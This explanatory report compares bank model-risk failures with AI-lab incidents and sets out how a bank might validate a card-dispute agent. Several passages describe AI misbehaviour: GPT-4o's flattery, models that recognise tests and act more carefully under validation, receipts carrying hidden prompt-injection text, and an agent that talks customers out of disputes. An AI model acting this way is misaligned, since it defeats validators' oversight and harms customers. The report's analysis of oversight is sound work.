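The checks on the first change were accurate. Anthropic knew it was trading some quality for speed, but many users did not want that trade. The second change had a bug that deleted old reasoning at every turn instead of once, so Claude kept working but progressively lost the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations on the third change, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

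Employees missed the bug partly because many of them used a different build of the product from the one customers had. Even when they tested the public build, an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found.

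### Poor methods or poor execution

Defenders of the borrowed methods can say that these firms applied them badly. JPMorgan took this view of its own loss. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) calls the CIO's judgment, execution and escalation poor. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, said the approval and implementation of the VaR model were "poorly done", according to IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) calls the loss a serious mistake and lists the remedies, including new managers for the CIO and better model governance.

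One way to test this defence is to ask whether a competent team, following the method as written, would have found the fault using the information it had at the time.

| Fault | Main cause | Check that would probably have caught it | Did the borrowed methods already include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's VaR error | A badly calculated measure | A full back-test, with the old model running alongside | Yes |
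| JPMorgan's $6.3 billion warning | A good measure ignored | Review by someone able to cut the positions | Yes |
| Zillow's losses | A changed market, plus aggressive bidding | A test on slower price growth and a cap on unsold homes | Yes, at banks |
| GPT-4o's flattery | A wrong measure, with testers' doubts set aside | A specific test for flattery | Only in general terms |
| Claude's routing error | A fault between model and software | Graded answers from each type of live server | Partly |
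| Claude Code's lost reasoning | A fault between model and software | A long session on the public build, resumed after an hour's break | Yes, if someone had thought of that case |

JPMorgan's case supports the defenders fairly well. The 2011 guidance called for outcomes analysis and independent review, and the bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months. But the failures of "execution" here include gaps in the bank's own policy. The task force found that the policy didn't require back-testing before approval, or require anyone to check how the CIO put an approved model into use. The reviewers were also under pressure from people who wanted a lower number. If a large bank with a dedicated review group couldn't resist that pressure, we can't reasonably assume that most firms will.

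Back-tests seem to have more effect when the results go to someone outside the firm. In spring 2025, losses at large US banks exceeded VaR more often than in any quarter since 2021. The arithmetic was the same as in 2012, but this time a supervisor was counting the breaches. The Federal Reserve then made JPMorgan hold billions more in capital, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*.

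The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are harder to explain as poor execution, because both companies largely followed their usual procedures and still got the wrong answer. A validation method should get credit only for the checks it requires. Almost any failure looks like a lapse in critical thinking afterwards, so if a method also got credit for everything an ideal reviewer might have asked, no case could count against it. Conceptual soundness does cover the GPT-4o case in the sense that a good reviewer would have asked whether a thumbs-up really measures a good answer, but the method should not get credit for that question unless it requires reviewers to ask it.

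The defenders have a stronger case on the remedies. Both companies responded mainly with more of the same methods, such as broader tests, slower releases and more checks on the live system. Neither concluded that testing and staged release were the wrong approach. On this evidence, the software methods were incomplete for language models and needed measures of quality that did not yet exist.

Defenders might also argue that the same checks had stopped many worse updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it doesn't say how many candidates its checks rejected, so we can't tell from its account how often they fail or how much they prevent. Hindsight also distorts the accounts. The testers' unease looks important because the update went wrong, and people would probably have forgotten the same remark about a successful update. JPMorgan's spreadsheet error became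 famous because of the $6.2 billion loss, and a bank that made the same error but was lucky enough to avoid a large loss might never have found it.

After the JPMorgan case, the Senate investigators recommended investigating models that substantially lower a bank's measured risk. A bank could apply this rule without first understanding the model, for example when it replays old applications through a new version of its loan model. If the new version predicts half as many defaults among the same people, someone outside the modelling team should find out why before the bank uses it to make loans.

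## Whether model-risk management can cover language models and agents

A bank can test a new loan model on old applications because the model gives each application a single number, which the bank can compare with the old model's number and eventually with whether the borrower repaid. A language model may write a different letter each time it gets the same application, and no later event will show which letter was right. US regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the model-risk guidance they issued in April 2026, and bankers, state officials and a former central banker have since disagreed about what banks and examiners should use instead.

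### The argument over the exclusion

Patrick Harker, who headed the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools for making sure that banks' AI systems operate safely. In June, The Daily Record (2026) reported that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. The examiners also asked about vendors, human oversight and "kill switches" that turn a system off. They needed no AI rule to ask these questions, which supports Harker's argument, but they also need a way to judge whether the answers are good enough.

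*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't fit language models but left a gap by not replacing it. The old framework gave each model an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. The commentary suggests asking whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without making a phone call. This is a good test because it takes almost no effort and a bank can't pass it with a written policy alone.

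A second commentary, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, calls traditional validation before launch "nearly impossible" for these tools because vendors keep updating them and employees keep finding new uses. Banks therefore have to manage the boundaries of acceptable use continuously. The commentary also warns that slow validation can leave a bank without defensive AI while attackers use similar tools freely. But it overstates how well banks understand older models when it says a bank can fully understand a credit model's behaviour in advance. Nobody fully understands a model made of several hundred decision trees, and European inspectors found severe faults in much simpler models that banks had already validated.

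Officials also disagree about how strictly to oversee AI. According to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight of low-risk uses. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take a stricter approach than the federal agencies.

Whether the old methods fit depends on the part of validation. Suppose, for example, that the bank uses an agent to handle disputed card payments. A customer writes that she doesn't recognise a $180 payment. The agent reads her message, looks up the payment, checks the bank's written policy and may ask the merchant for evidence. It then credits her account, refuses the claim or passes the case to an employee, and writes to tell her what it has done. It handles 10,000 such conversations a month.

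### Letters with no right answer

The bank can check the agent's decision to credit or refuse against something like a true outcome by investigating who made the payment. The letter explaining a refusal can't be checked this way, because hundreds of different letters would be acceptable and two experienced employees might disagree about which of two is clearer.

When there is no outcome to compare a language model's output with, a validator can check the output against a list of requirements. A bank's letter about a decision, for example, must give the right amount and the real reason, explain how to appeal, and promise nothing that the bank won't do. Code can check the amount, and people or a second language model can grade the rest. But this grading can miss faults that the list doesn't cover. OpenAI's checks missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them tested for it.

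Even for the agent's decisions, the bank hears about only some of the mistakes. Suppose the agent refuses 1,000 disputes and 80 of the refusals are wrong. If a quarter of those 80 customers complain, the bank learns of 20 errors and may think the error rate is 2% when it is 8%. Employees could estimate the rate more accurately by reinvestigating 300 refusals chosen at random. On average they would find about 24 errors, which would put the true rate between about 5% and 11%.

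This is the selective-labels problem again, but it is much cheaper to fix here than in lending. Reinvestigating a refusal takes an employee's time, whereas a bank has to lend to a rejected applicant to learn whether they would repay.

### The same dispute, run eight times

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and usually picking one at random according to those probabilities. An agent given the same dispute twice can therefore issue a credit the first time and refuse it the second. Turning the randomness off reduces this variation but often doesn't remove it, because rounding differences on the vendor's servers can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. A validator who runs each test case once sees only one of the agent's possible responses.

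One proposed remedy is to run every case many times and estimate how often each result occurs. Shunyu Yao and colleagues did this in *τ-bench* (2024), which tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that change a database. A run succeeds only if the final database matches the one a correct agent would have left.

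Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds on c out of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs, for example, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single runs in the shop, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task, was only about 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if GPT-4o had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others. The actual figure lies between the two, so the agent was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. Current models are much stronger, but a validator still needs to know whether an agent's failures are concentrated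 in certain tasks or spread across all of them.

Suppose two versions of the dispute agent each decide 90% of cases correctly. The first always gets the same tenth of the cases wrong, while the second has a one-in-ten chance of error on every case. A test with one run per case can't distinguish them, but their pass^8 scores are 90% and 43%. The bank could fix the first version by sending that kind of dispute to employees. It could fix the second by running each dispute five times and following the majority, which would be right 99% of the time if the errors are independent. Voting wouldn't help the first version.

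Repeated runs are a poor way to measure the average, though. With m cases and k runs of each, the standard error of the success rate is

√((B + W/k) / m)

where B is the variance between cases in their chance of success, and W is the average variance between runs of the same case. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, B and W add up to 0.09. Suppose B is 0.06 and W is 0.03.

| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
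|---|---|---|
| 500 cases, one run each | 500 | 1.3 points |
| 500 cases, ten runs each | 5,000 | 1.1 points |
| 5,000 cases, one run each | 5,000 | 0.4 points |

The validator should run each case more times to measure how consistent the agent is, and add more cases to measure how accurate it is. Finding rare failures can require both. If a particular dispute triggers a serious error in one run out of 100, the validator needs about 300 runs of that dispute to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. If only one dispute in 1,000 is of this kind, a test set of 300 disputes has a 74% chance of containing none, and rerunning the set won't help.

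Language models can be tested faster than loan models. The bank can run a language model on 5,000 old disputes overnight, but it has to wait a year to see which loans default. Grading the output is the slow part, because although code can check the credits in seconds, people would need 250 hours to read 5,000 letters at three minutes each.

### One vendor's model, forty uses

The bank probably buys its language model from a vendor, which can change it. Many vendors let customers keep a fixed version for a while, but they eventually retire it. The bank can test the replacement by running a stored set of old disputes through both versions and reading the cases where their outputs differ.

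Variation between runs complicates comparing the old version with the new one. Suppose a bank runs the old version twice on the same 300 stored disputes and gets different decisions in 15. If the old and new versions then disagree on 18, the update probably changed little, but if they disagree on 60, employees should read all 60. Without comparing two runs of the old version, the bank would not know how many disagreements to expect from variation alone.

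In practice, continuous validation would mean running such tests on a schedule and after every known change. It differs from monitoring because the bank chooses the cases and knows the right decisions. The bank also has a financial reason to do it, since it would bear most of the cost of a bad update. The first American Banker commentary points out that vendors' contracts cap the vendors' liability at twelve months of fees, and that since January insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from standard liability policies.

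Bank validators approve a model for a stated purpose, but a language model has several. Just before the agencies announced the exclusion, *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) described banks racing to understand the risks of these multi-purpose systems. The model behind the dispute agent might also summarise credit files and answer employees' questions about holiday pay. Good results on disputes are little evidence that it summarises credit files well, so each use needs its own tests. If the bank has forty uses for the model, one update makes all forty sets of test results out of date.

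No validation team could redo all forty at once, so the bank has to rank them. Meghji, in a newsletter that advises banks, recommends writing down the ranking criteria before classifying anything, then putting the high-tier uses through the existing model-risk programme. Where the programme doesn't fit, the bank should record the gap and the control that compensates for it. The advice is sensible, partly because it keeps the validators who already know how to challenge a model. But it won't work if the compensating control is always a person checking the output, since someone who approves several hundred letters a day will soon stop reading them closely.

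### What the validator approves

The dispute agent's behaviour depends on the model, but also on the bank's dispute policy, the agent's instructions, its tools and the records it can search. If a lawyer rewrites one paragraph of the policy, the agent may decide the next case differently even though the vendor has changed nothing. Faults in the software around an unchanged model made Claude Code worse for several weeks.

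The validator therefore has to approve a whole configuration: the model version, the instructions, the tools and their permissions, and the sources of the documents the agent reads. A change to any of these could be material. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* also treats the whole system as the object of review, and its test is whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records. Banks can already do much of this with version control, which can record a change to any part of the configuration unless a vendor makes the change without announcing it.

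Some of the documents come from people with a stake in the result. A merchant could send a receipt with hidden text that instructs the agent to reject the dispute, an attack known as prompt injection. Borrowers can enter false incomes into a logistic regression, but they can't give it new instructions. Validators used to credit models would have to learn from security engineers how to test for such attacks.

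Long tasks also give errors more chances to occur. If the agent takes ten steps, each right 99% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, it completes about 90% of disputes without error. This figure assumes that errors are independent, which is only roughly true. An agent may also notice and repair an earlier mistake. When several agents work in sequence, the output of one becomes the input of the next, a risk raised in the first American Banker commentary. A second agent built on the same model is a weak check on the first, because it may misread the same blurred receipt in the same way.

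### When a model recognises the test

System cards, the reports that AI developers publish about new models, now describe models that show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Such a model might follow the dispute policy more carefully during validation than it does with customers. Adding more test cases wouldn't solve this, because the model might recognise those as tests too.

Most of the other difficulties are worse versions of problems that banks already have, but test recognition is new to banks. A loan formula gives the same prediction for the same inputs whether a validator or a loan officer enters them, and all the bank's tests rely on that.

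The bank can make its tests harder to recognise by replaying real disputes, including the spelling mistakes and irrelevant attachments. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. Suppose the agent passes 12% of cases to employees during testing and 7% once it is live. If the two sets of disputes are similar, the gap suggests that the agent is more cautious under test. But the gap could have another cause, such as harder test cases. To check, a validator could rerun some of last week's live disputes as a test and see whether the decisions change. This check assumes that the agent can't distinguish the replay from the original.

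### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The title comes from a recent executive order that renamed the technology. "Super intelligence" means what the law previously called artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", rather than a machine cleverer than people.

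The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The last column of this table applies them to the dispute agent.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example for the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Whether it issues credits or only recommends them |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Customers lose money, or fraudsters gain it |
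| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | An employee must approve large credits |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | A named manager sees the error figures every week |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | A switch sends every dispute to employees |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Repeated tests, complete records and an internal audit |

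In an illustrative method, the framework suggests sorting systems into risk tiers by their potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which the OCC uses to mean how far the bank lets the system act in place of a person. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments might therefore rank as riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Under the April guidance, by contrast, complexity helps decide what counts as a model, and simple rule-based software doesn't count. The November approach is better for agents because the damage an agent can do depends mainly on what it can access or change.

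Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further factors, including reversibility and the scope of the system's permissions. Reversibility matters a lot for the dispute agent because the bank can usually take back a mistaken credit the next day but may never recover money sent to an account abroad.

The OCC also considers some model-risk principles potentially useful for generative and agentic AI, according to Morrison Foerster. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the consequences, how fast the system changes, how much its results vary between runs and how much the bank relies on vendors. In April, less than seven months earlier, the agencies had excluded these systems from those principles. Rapid change was a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason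 to set aside ideas as general as effective challenge.

The section on monitoring suggests "in-line real time observability" that covers average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm. An in-line check examines an action before it takes effect. Suppose one in 1,000 of the dispute agent's conversations, or ten a month, would lead to a serious error. A check that catches 90% of these and wrongly stops 2% of the others would stop nine bad actions and about 200 good ones a month. Employees could review them all in about 17 hours, at five minutes each. That is a reasonable amount of work to prevent nine serious errors that would be easy to miss in an average success rate of 99.9%.

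The framework is not binding. It sets no expectations for banks, not even that they use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably still read it closely, since they typically comply with such documents, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). Their voluntary compliance matters because an examiner who found that the dispute agent had no spending limit could not force a change by citing either the framework or the April guidance.

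The November framework partly supports Harker's side, since the OCC tells examiners to build on existing practice rather than treat AI as a separate category of risk. It also fills part of the gap criticized in the first American Banker commentary, at least for the banks the OCC supervises. Canada will be a useful comparison from May 2027, when E-23 brings language models under a general model-risk rule.

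### What state examiners may ask for

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released its *AI Supervisory Framework* on 16 September, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, seven weeks before the OCC published its own guide. The framework covers state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial companies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that it contains questions, documents to request and risk tiers, and that states supervise about 79% of US banks. Many of those banks are presumably far below the $30 billion in assets at which the federal guidance is mainly aimed.

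Examiners may begin by asking where a bank uses AI. A bank that answers "nowhere" could still have to produce its software and vendor inventories, list of approved tools and records of recent platform changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026). The bank may not know that a vendor's update added AI to a product it already had, or that staff rely on unapproved tools.

Asking for these records is a practical way to deal with vendors' changes, because the records exist even if nobody at the bank noticed that a vendor had added a language model to a product. The bank could use them to see that something changed and when, but it would still have to test whether the product works, and a small bank may have nobody who can do that.

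### Three checks on the dispute agent

Suppose the bank applies everything the borrowed methods offer. Before launch, validators replay 2,000 old disputes in a copy of the bank's systems, running the 200 hardest ten times each. Engineers trace every live conversation and store the full text. The agent can credit only the card with the disputed charge, up to $200 per dispute and $20,000 a day, and an employee must approve anything larger.

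| Fault | Validation | Tracing | Limits on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads $18.00 as $180.00 and credits too much | Probably catches it, if the old disputes include poor scans | Shows the error if someone compares the two amounts | Miss it, because $180 is under the limit |
| A payment tool times out, and the agent issues the credit twice | Catches it only if a tester simulates a timeout | Shows two credits for one dispute | Stop it if the two credits exceed $200 |
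| A vendor's update makes the agent refuse more disputes | Misses it until someone reruns the tests | Shows a new model version and a rising refusal rate | Miss it, because a refusal costs the bank nothing |
| Hidden text in a receipt tells the agent to credit a stranger's card | Catches it only if a tester tried such an attack | Shows the text and the attempt | Block it |
| The agent talks customers out of disputing a payment | Probably misses it | Shows an ordinary conversation | Miss it |

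The limits are the most dependable of the three against large, sudden losses, because they work even if nobody foresaw the fault. The agent handles about 330 conversations a day. If a fault made it credit $200 in every one, the limits would hold the bank's loss that day to $20,000 instead of $66,000. But small errors can stay under any limit. If the agent issues 200 credits on a normal day and adds $10 to each, the bank loses $2,000 a day, or about $730,000 a year. A simple program that uses the traces to compare each credit with the disputed amount would find this error on the first day.

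The fault in the last row is the hardest to find. Suppose a customer writes, "I don't remember this payment, what is it?" The agent replies politely that someone entered the right PIN, so the payment must be hers. This reasoning is wrong because a thief can learn a PIN, but the customer gives up. The agent has used none of its permissions and triggered no error. The validators' test set includes only disputes that customers filed, so it has no cases where the customer gave up before filing. Her conversation is in the traces along with 10,000 others from that month, and an automated grader might give it high marks for being clear and courteous.

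The bank could find the problem by sending 2% of conversations to employees at random. This is a randomised trial, like those used to test drugs. Suppose 70% of those 200 customers file a dispute, compared with 62% of the customers who talk to the agent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time, and if the gap is real, the agent is deterring nearly 800 customers a month from filing disputes. The bank doesn't need to define a good conversation or guess the fault in advance, but its employees must give correct answers. If they give customers the same wrong answer about PINs as the agent does, the two groups will file disputes at the same rate and the trial won't reveal the problem.
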